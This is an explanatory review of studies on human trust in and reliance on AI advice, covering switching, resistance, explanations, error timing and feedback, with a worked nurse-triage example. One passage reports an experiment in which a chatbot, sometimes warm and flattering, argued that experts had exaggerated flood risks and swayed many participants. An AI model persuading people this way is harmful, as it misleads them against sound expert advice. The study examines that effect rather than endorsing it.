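*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two reasons why people with AI advice do worse than they could. Following the AI too often or too rarely causes "reliance loss". Following it the right number of times but in the wrong cases causes "discrimination loss".

If the nurse had enough information to spot every mistake that only she or only the AI made, she could get 95 patients right. If she always follows the AI, she gets 15 fewer right, all because of reliance loss. If she follows it at random in 62.5% of disagreements, she gets 18.75 fewer right on average, all because of discrimination loss. Adjusting how much she trusts the AI might eliminate the reliance loss, but it wouldn't help her tell in which cases to follow it.

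Discrimination loss can be the larger problem. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, over- and underreliance accounted for only a small part of the total loss, so getting people to follow the AI the right number of times would have helped only a little.

Guo and colleagues also judge people by the information they had, rather than by which answers turned out to be right. Suppose the nurse who got 85 right had only one clue, whether the AI's reasons fitted the patient. The AI was right in 20 of the 25 disagreements where its reasons fitted, and in 5 of the 15 where they didn't. She followed it when its reasons fitted and otherwise kept her own answer. By Schemmer and colleagues' measures, she wrongly switched five times and wrongly kept her own answer five times. By Guo and colleagues' standard, she lost nothing, because no other use of that clue would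 have given her more right answers.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, study the more common situation in which people see the AI's suggestion before they have an answer of their own. They count how many of all its suggestions people follow. If an AI is right 70% of the time and a person follows 70% of its yes-or-no suggestions, the final answers can be anywhere from 40% to 100% correct. If the person can't tell good suggestions from bad, the expected figure is

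0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

The first product is the correct suggestions she follows, and the second is the wrong ones she overrides.

The more accurate an AI is, the fewer of its suggestions a person can override and still do better than the AI alone. To have any chance of being more accurate than the AI, a person has to follow more than 2 × accuracy − 100% of its suggestions. For an AI that is right 70% of the time, that means more than 40% of them, and for one that is right 90% of the time, more than 80%.

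Opposite changes in behaviour can also produce the same final accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who can't tell when a 70% accurate AI is right and who follow half of its suggestions, so half of their answers are correct. One kind of explanation leads them to follow only 30% of the suggestions, all of them correct. Another leads them to follow 90%, and the 10% they override are all correct suggestions that they should have followed. Both explanations raise final accuracy to 60%.

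The nurse has an advantage over these people because she answers before seeing the advice. If she followed 85 of the AI's 100 suggestions and picked the 15 to reject at random, she would expect to get 71 right, but she would expect to get 76 right if she picked those 15 at random from only the suggestions that differ from her own answer. The AI is right for 92% of the patients on whom they agree and 62.5% of those on whom they disagree, so disagreement is a clue that the AI may be wrong. However, Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may stick too closely to their first guess.

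A high rate of agreement with an AI is not good evidence that the AI helps. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) examined over 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical studies. The clinicians agreed with the AI in up to 81% of cases, but its effect on the quality of their decisions varied widely. In the study of MRI scans, they tended to keep their first answers, which limited how much the AI could help.

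### Dermatologists and skin lesions

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* shows how trust was related to both correct switching and correct resistance. In 2023, 223 dermatologists each rated 24 pictures of skin lesions from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). After each rating, they saw the AI's rating and could change their own. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate and made it wrong for five randomly chosen pictures.

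The advice raised the dermatologists' accuracy by one percentage point, to about 65%. They would have reached 79% by adopting the AI's answer every time. They switched answers in 139 (10%) of the 1,384 cases where they were wrong and the AI was right. They resisted the AI's advice in 487 (86%) of the 569 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong.

The 86% isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement, because people who hardly ever switch will resist nearly all wrong advice. The two scores add up to just under 96%, slightly less than we would expect from people who switched at random. The scoring may partly explain this, because it counted any rating from 41 to 60 as wrong. Moving a malignant lesion's rating from 70 to 50 after wrong advice counted as a new mistake, but moving it from 30 to 50 after correct advice didn't count as a correction. The weight of advice, which includes partial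 moves, was slightly higher for correct advice than for wrong advice.

For each extra point of trust in the AI on a five-point scale, dermatologists switched to correct advice about 5 percentage points more often and resisted wrong advice about 7 points less often. Trust seems to have made them more willing to switch, but not better at choosing when to. However, they rated their trust only after classifying the pictures, so the task may have influenced their trust rather than the reverse.

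More trust might still have helped slightly, because the AI was right in most disagreements. If we apply those slopes to all the cases, one more point of trust would mean about 69 more corrections and 40 more mistakes. The net gain of 29 is about half a percentage point of accuracy.

The paper reports that trust explained 24.1% of the variance in correct switching and 21% of the variance in correct resistance. These figures are almost certainly correlations (R) rather than shares of variance (R²). With a single predictor, we can work out R² from the F statistic and its degrees of freedom:

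correct switching: 13.9 / (13.9 + 222) = 0.059

correct resistance: 10.2 / (10.2 + 222) = 0.044

The square roots are 0.24 and 0.21, which match the published percentages, so trust explained about 6% and 4% of the variance. The same formula gives the paper's 5.8% for the weight of advice.

Confidence may have been a better guide than trust. Dermatologists who were more confident in their first answers were right more often and resisted wrong advice more often. They showed no detectable drop in correct switching, although at 10% the rate had little room to drop. More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and were less willing to follow it, but years of experience had no significant correlation with accuracy.

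The same data can also make overreliance look common or rare, depending on the measure. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten measured correct switching and correct resistance, and another ten took what they call the "traditional view", which compares the AI's advice only with the final answer. By the traditional method, the dermatologists over-relied in 56% of the cases where the AI was wrong (625 of 1,115). But in 543 of those 625 cases, they had already made the mistake before seeing the advice. When they started with the right answer, wrong advice misled them only 14% of the time.

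Underreliance, by contrast, rises from 30% if we count every wrong final answer after correct advice to 90% if we count only cases in which the dermatologist started with a wrong answer. A hospital that saw only the 56% overreliance and 30% underreliance might try to make its dermatologists more sceptical of the AI, when their main problem was that they hardly ever changed their minds.

### Explanations that make people follow more advice

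Explanations can have opposite effects on switching to correct advice and resisting wrong advice, much as trust did among the dermatologists. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw examples with the AI's advice were better at switching to correct advice than people who saw only which features the AI had used, but worse at resisting wrong advice than people who got no explanation. The estimates are imprecise, and the drop in resistance to wrong advice could be anywhere between 1.0% and 24.6%.

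A single score for appropriate reliance can hide this trade-off. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they also made people more likely to follow the AI, and the experiment did not detect a difference in this effect between cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, people corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

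The nurse's 100 patients show how this can happen. If she follows the AI in a random half of the disagreements, she gets 75 right, and if she follows it in all of them, she gets 80. Her score improves although she is no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Always following the AI helps while it is more accurate than she is, but would do harm if a software update reversed that.

### Different systems and different questions

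People who use several AI systems need a different level of trust for each, and often for each kind of question. In the comparison of triage decisions for children, ChatGPT 4o matched physicians far more often than Grok 3 did, so the two systems warranted different levels of trust.

Two systems that know equally much can also deserve different levels of trust if one guesses more often. Suppose two language models know the answers to the same questions. When they don't know, one guesses 60% of the time and the other 10%, and otherwise they admit that they don't know. If all the guesses are wrong, these are the shares of their answers that are right (the numbers are invented):

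| Questions out of 100 to which both models know the answer | Model that guesses often | Model that rarely guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 97% | 99% |
| 70 | 80% | 96% |
| 40 | 53% | 87% |

A person could trust both models about equally on easy questions. On the hardest questions, an answer from the model that often guesses is little better than a coin toss, while an answer from the other model is usually right. Someone who had tested both models only on easy questions would have no reason to expect this difference, so her trust could be well calibrated for those questions but badly wrong for the ones on which she most needed help.

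### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that researchers apply trust calibration to many decisions it doesn't suit. They accept that it is useful in what decision theorists call small worlds, where people know the options, the possible outcomes and what would count as a correct answer. In large worlds, people don't know some of these things and may have no way to find out.

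Benk and Sokol give the example of a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in heavy fog, with a storm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Benk and Sokol ask what we could learn from her trust in the tool about whether she decided well.

The example is less of a problem for calibration than it seems. Lee and See define trust in terms of a person's goals, and the hiker presumably wanted to get home safely. If the tool was good at measuring distances and she trusted it to keep her safe, she trusted it for the wrong function, which is a failure of functional specificity. The injury also doesn't show that she chose badly, since the other path might have been more dangerous. But the example shows that researchers can go wrong by comparing trust with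 an AI's accuracy on a question other than the one the person cares about.

Benk and Sokol's claim that calibration requires a correct answer is better supported. A biopsy can usually settle whether a lesion is malignant, so it makes sense to measure correct switching among dermatologists. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single objectively correct answer. If people ask an AI whether to leave their jobs, researchers can't count the cases in which it was right and they were wrong, so they can't calculate either measure. Triage falls in between, because physicians can agree on a patient's triage level without knowing what would have happened if the patient had waited.

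An AI may also change what people want, which changes the standard for judging its advice. Suppose an AI recommends a better-paid job to someone, and their conversation leads her to care more about money. A year later she is pleased with the job and concludes that she was right to trust the AI. By the standards she had before the conversation, she might have been better off staying in her old job. More specific trust wouldn't solve this, because it isn't clear whether her trust should match her old standards or her new ones.

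Benk and Sokol make the related objection that Guo and colleagues' framework assumes we already know the goals and what each outcome is worth. This does limit the framework, but it is not a reason to abandon it for skin lesions. Benk and Sokol say that trust still matters, and that they object to using calibration as a general-purpose approach.

They also point out that following an AI is only one way to deal with uncertainty. The hiker could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone more experienced. The nurse likewise doesn't have to choose between her own answer and the AI's. Suppose a ten-minute test always shows which answer is right. She would get 95 patients right if she used it in all 40 disagreements, instead of the 80 she gets by always following the AI. The tests would take 400 minutes, or about 27 minutes for each extra right answer.

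But to decide whether the tests are worth the time, the nurse needs to know how often the AI is right when it disagrees with her. If it were right in 39 of the 40 disagreements, she would spend the same 400 minutes to catch one AI mistake. So an accurate view of the AI still helps her, even when the best decision is to test rather than to follow or reject its advice.

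## When trust changes, does reliance change with it?

If trust controls how much people rely on an AI, changing their trust should change their reliance in the same direction. Experience can change trust, for instance when a nurse sees the triage AI make a mistake. A redesign that makes the AI explain its advice or sound friendlier might also change it. Few experiments have tried such changes and measured both trust and reliance. In those that did, one often changed without the other.

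### When a system gets better or worse

In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) analysed data from 80 people who judged 300 pictures made up of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49. Participants chose the more common colour, saw an automated aid's answer, and then gave a final answer. The aid's accuracy rose in six steps from 50% to 100% for half of the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the other half. Every ten pictures, participants rated their trust in the aid on a slider.

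Average trust didn't detectably change in either group. But when the aid disagreed with them, people switched to its answer more often as it improved (by about 2 percentage points per step) and less often as it got worse (by about 3 points per step). Neither trend was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between them was.

It looks as if people's behaviour responded to something that their trust ratings missed. However, the switch rate can follow accuracy even if nobody learns anything about the aid. Suppose someone's first answer is right 70% of the time. When the aid disagrees, she switches in 50% of the cases where she was wrong, because she tends to be less sure of those, and in 30% of the cases where she was right. If the aid is always right, every disagreement is her mistake, so she switches 50% of the time. If the aid is right half the time, only 30% of the disagreements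 are her mistakes, and her switch rate is

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.36

The 14-point difference is about as large as the changes in the experiment. Holland and colleagues suspect that participants couldn't tell when their first answers were wrong. If so, this explanation fails. They didn't report separate switch rates for right and wrong first answers, which would settle the question.

Participants also seem to have had no feedback on which answers were right, and people adapt poorly without it. In a study by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people answered 30 tricky questions and then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer in some groups and the wrong answer in others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation,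 a previously helpful model persuaded them 67% of the time and a previously unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% for the helpful model and 48% for the unhelpful one. These figures measure persuasion, which is closer to reliance than to trust. People relied heavily on the model from the beginning rather than warming to it as it proved helpful, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence that it was wrong.

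People's ratings of an AI system can barely change even when they get feedback. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) revisit their experiment in which 240 people estimated an AI's accuracy and changed their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. After seeing whether the AI was right, people left their estimate unchanged 67.3% of the time. When they did change it, they moved it about 95% as far as the rule requires. That figure doesn't mean people are nearly perfect learners, because it excludes all the cases in which they didn't react.

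Some of the unchanged estimates may reflect rounding. Suppose a nurse expects the AI to be right for 80% of patients, as firmly as if she had seen it get eight out of ten right. One more correct suggestion should raise her estimate to 9/11, or 82%, and she might not bother to move the slider. A wrong suggestion should lower it to 8/11, or 73%, a change she is more likely to report. But rounding can't easily explain the flat trust ratings in the colour experiment, where the aid's accuracy changed by 50 points over 300 pictures, and lack of feedback seems a more likely explanation there.

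### How many errors, how bad and when

In Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 Americans watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams and fail one, three or five times. They then bid real money for the chance to use it on new diagrams, where each success earned them 50 cents. Bids averaged 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

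If people cared only about their chance of winning, a bid of 27 cents would mean they expected the tool to succeed 54% of the time, and a bid of 21 cents would mean 42%. Between those two groups, the tool's success rate in the demonstration fell 40 points, from 90% to 50%, but the success rate implied by their bids fell only 12 points. These percentages are rough because the bids may also have reflected the effort of writing instructions for the tool, but reliance still fell much less than one might expect as errors increased.

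Errors on easy diagrams did not detectably lower bids more than errors on hard ones. They had a slightly worse effect on people's ratings of how useful they expected AI to be (p = 0.036, one-sided test), so the difficulty of the diagram may have slightly affected opinions but not behaviour.

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images that an AI had classified. They asked participants to imagine being military operators looking for threats or moderators protecting children on social media. In most groups, the AI wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after the last image.

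Trust averaged 3.27 in the groups assigned to minor errors and 3.03 in those assigned to severe ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last. If participants had given all 14 images equal weight, they would have trusted the AI equally whether the error came first or last, so they seem to have given the most recent image too much weight.

Freel and colleagues conclude that late, severe errors damage trust in the military setting but not on social media. Compared with seeing no error, seeing a severe error at the end lowered trust by a significant 0.85 points in the military setting and a non-significant 0.55 points on social media. But their overall analysis found no significant effect of the setting, alone or in combination with severity and timing. With about 23 people in each group, the true drops could easily be the same size.

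Other research suggests that early errors do more harm than later ones. *When Algorithms Err* reports two experiments in which a substantial error's effect on reliance depended on whether the error came early or late and on how people used the algorithm. Despite its title, Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* summarises research on the timing of errors. It says that people lose more trust after early mistakes and tend to forgive later ones.

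Both patterns can occur, depending on when researchers measure trust. Right after an error, a nurse who has seen the AI get 100 patients right has good reason to forgive it, while a nurse on her first day doesn't. But if both have seen the same number of patients by the end of the week, the one who saw the error on Monday has had four days to regain her trust in the AI. Freel and colleagues measured trust only at the end and didn't measure reliance, so their results don't show whether people would have stopped following the AI.

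### Learning about a system you have stopped using

Lee and See's feedback loop implies that an error can have lasting effects if it makes people stop using a system, because they then stop learning about it. Suppose a triage AI is right for 80% of patients, but a group of nurses expect it to be right for 75%. Each nurse holds that estimate as firmly as if she had seen the AI assess four patients and get three right. She will stop consulting it if her estimate falls below 70%.

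If the first suggestion is wrong, her estimate falls to 3/5, or 60%, and she stops. If the first is right and the second is wrong, it rises to 80%, falls to 4/6, or 67%, and she stops then. The chance of one or the other is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36

More than a third of the nurses therefore give up on a good AI within two patients, even though they all interpret the evidence correctly. Once they stop using it, they can't find out that they were unlucky, so their estimates will stay too low. A nurse who overestimates the AI keeps using it, so she can correct her estimate when she sees its mistakes. Psychologists call this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after a cat that sits on a hot stove once and then avoids all stoves, including cold ones.

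People can have the same problem even if they see every suggestion. Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan model it in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* with the example of a machine that advises on biopsies. A doctor who overrules the machine and doesn't do the biopsy may never learn whether there was a tumour. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* points out that people may keep overriding a machine because their circumstances prevent them from learning how good it is, not necessarily because they inherently mistrust machines.

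If the nurse orders an ECG only when she already suspects a heart problem, she will learn how often the AI is right when they agree, but not how often it is right when she thinks the patient is fine, which is when it could help her most. A hospital could fix this by following up a random sample of the patients for whom nurses rejected the AI's advice and telling the nurses the outcomes.

### Explanations and trust

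Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable an AI is and how much people trust it. They call this correlation "moderate" in the abstract and "weak" in the results section. "Weak" seems fairer, since explainability accounts for only 4% of the variance in trust.

The correlation between explanations and trust also varies between studies. From the spread that Atf and Lewis report, we would expect the true correlation to be between 0.01 and 0.38 in most settings. Their analysis doesn't cover reliance. If explanations affect behaviour only through trust, we can estimate the correlation between explanations and behaviour by multiplying 0.20 by 0.26, the average correlation between trust and behaviour in Yu's meta-analysis. The result is about 0.05.

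More trust would not necessarily improve reliance. Suppose the nurse is right for 70% of patients and the AI for 60%. Each case has two possible answers, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI is right only 39% of the time (0.18 / 0.46). If good-looking explanations lead her to switch to the AI's answer in 100 more of these disagreements, she will correct about 39 mistakes and make about 61 new ones.

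Lowering trust for good reasons may not help either. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) tested support that helped people notice when an AI's stated confidence didn't match its accuracy. People trusted the stated confidence less, as they should have, but they also trusted the AI's predictions less. Their decisions with the AI didn't improve overall.

### Answering before or after seeing the advice

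Another way to change how people use an AI is to make them answer first. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked about 300 people to imagine working in a university's student support office and to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. Half the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately, and half saw it only after making their own. Within each half, some also saw which facts about the student supported the prediction. The AI was wrong about four students, and participants never learned which ones. They rated their trust after the last student.

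An earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found that answering before seeing the AI's prediction reduced overreliance, presumably because it made people think. Spillner and colleagues instead found that people who answered first accepted wrong predictions more often, with odds about 1.6 times as high. Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong prediction when she sees it immediately would have a 61% chance if she answered first. Yet answering first had no overall effect on trust.

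Explanations had almost the reverse effect. They raised average trust from 3.20 to 3.34 out of 5 among people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction, and lowered it from 3.25 to 3.09 among people who saw the prediction immediately. But the explanations had no detectable effect on how often people agreed with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

Perhaps an explanation is more convincing to someone who has already thought about the case and can compare reasons. It is less clear why answering first would increase overreliance. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had put effort into their own answers were more open to the AI's. The result also depends on four students, the same ones for every participant, so it might not hold for different AI mistakes.

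The finding raises a problem for research on reliance, because researchers need a person's first answer to calculate a switch rate. If answering first changes how people respond to advice, the switch rate may not show how they would behave if they saw the AI's answer from the start.

### Warm and personalised chatbots

In *Personalized to Persuade*, 407 people in the UK decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a flood-barrier project in a fictional city. After talking to a chatbot that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, they decided again. The chatbot made the same arguments to everyone, but its style varied. The warm version praised people's questions and used emojis. The personalised version explained its points with analogies from the person's job, studies or hobbies. Other participants got both styles or neither.

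In every group, 38% to 44% of participants switched from approving the budget to rejecting it, which was more than half of those who had approved it at first. Neither warmth nor personalisation had a detectable effect on trust or on these decisions, although participants noticed both. They did affect confidence in the experts. The plain chatbot lowered this confidence most. A chatbot that was only warm or only personalised lowered it by about 7 points less on a 100-point scale, and one that was both lowered it about as much as the plain version.

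Trust in the chatbot's competence predicted who followed it, but emotional trust didn't. Participants who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI rated the chatbot as slightly less competent, yet followed it more.

Neither style changed trust, so these results don't show that reliance stays the same when trust changes. People may also have rated the chatbot as competent because they had just followed it, since the researchers measured trust after the final decision. And because no group reconsidered the budget without talking to a chatbot, we don't know how many people would have changed their minds anyway.

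### Adjusting the advice to the person's trust

An AI could also respond to trust instead of trying to change it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Tejas Srinivasan and Jesse Thomason had laypeople answer science questions and doctors diagnose patients from lists of symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. For every problem, they answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

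People who had just reported more trust were more likely to switch to the AI's answer on the next problem. Each rating came before the next problem, so the switch couldn't have caused it. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. These comparisons pool everyone's answers, so they mix differences between doctors with changes within individual doctors.

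The researchers then tried to offset the effects of very low and very high trust. When a person's trust was below 5, the AI added a few sentences supporting its answer. In the three settings tested, this reduced underreliance by 13% to 31% at moments of low trust and raised final accuracy by 10% to 19%. When trust was above 8, the AI gave reasons why it might be wrong. At moments of high trust, these counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% and raised accuracy by 8% to 20%. Using both kinds of explanation in this way gave the best results overall.

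Showing supporting explanations for every problem was less useful and made the doctors less accurate. This may be because people saw many persuasive explanations of wrong answers when they were already inclined to agree.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested delays that gave people no new information. Making people wait ten seconds before their final answer reduced overreliance when trust was high, but showing "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds didn't reduce underreliance when trust was low. A pause may be enough to make people doubt the AI's answer, but they need a reason to accept an answer they were about to reject.

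An experiment with a real language model, Llama 3.1, and 30 people in each group had similar results. Underreliance at low trust was 44.4% with the adjusted explanations and 65.1% without them, and overreliance at high trust was 42.4% with them and 56.4% without. Across all moments of low or high trust, the sum of the two error rates fell from 83.5% to 68.2%. This drop is the most encouraging result because random switching would give a sum of about 100%, so a lower sum means that people got better at telling good advice from bad.

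The counter-explanations may have helped partly because of how the model generated them. It answered each question ten times, and could generate a counter-explanation only if at least one attempt had reached the other answer. A counter-explanation therefore indicated that the model was less confident, although people could also see its confidence.

The researchers assigned people to groups at random, but comparing the groups only at moments of low trust can undo that randomization, because the explanations could affect how much people trusted the AI later. People who still had low trust after several explanations may have differed from those who had low trust without any. Comparing the groups across all disagreements avoids this problem, and the improvements were mostly smaller in that comparison.

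A hospital would also find the method hard to use, because it requires knowing how much the nurse trusts the AI. Asking her after every patient would be tiresome. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways to estimate trust from the history of answers, but the estimates correlated with people's own ratings at only 0.25 to 0.51. High trust also isn't always a problem. If the AI is much more accurate than the nurse, talking her out of its advice could do harm.

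### Which changes affected trust, reliance or both?

| Change | Trust | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| The aid becomes more or less accurate (Holland and colleagues) | No detectable change | Followed accuracy |
| People see more errors (Anthis and colleagues) | Not measured | Fell |
| A severe error comes last (Freel and colleagues) | Fell | Not measured |
| People answer before seeing the advice (Spillner and colleagues) | No overall change | Accepted more wrong advice |
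| The AI explains its predictions (Spillner and colleagues) | Rose if people answered first, otherwise fell | No detectable change |
| The chatbot is warm or personalised (*Personalized to Persuade*) | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Explanations depend on trust (*Adjust for Trust*) | Used to choose the explanation | Fewer mistakes in following or rejecting advice |

None of these changes clearly affected both trust and reliance. Both fell when the simulated car in Ebinger and colleagues' study swerved in the rain, but a swerve gives drivers a reason to take the wheel even if their trust hasn't changed.

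We shouldn't conclude that reliance never follows trust, because most of the changes in trust were too small to test it. In the experiment with student predictions, explanations changed trust by about 0.15 points, or a quarter of a standard deviation. Trust had a correlation of 0.25 with how often people agreed with the AI, and agreement had a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points. Even if that whole correlation came from trust affecting agreement, the expected change would be

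0.15 / 0.63 × 0.25 × 12.5 ≈ 0.7 percentage points

Raising trust by a full point on the five-point scale would raise agreement by only about 5 percentage points. The explanations raised trust by far less than a point, so an experiment with 300 people has almost no chance of detecting the resulting change in agreement.
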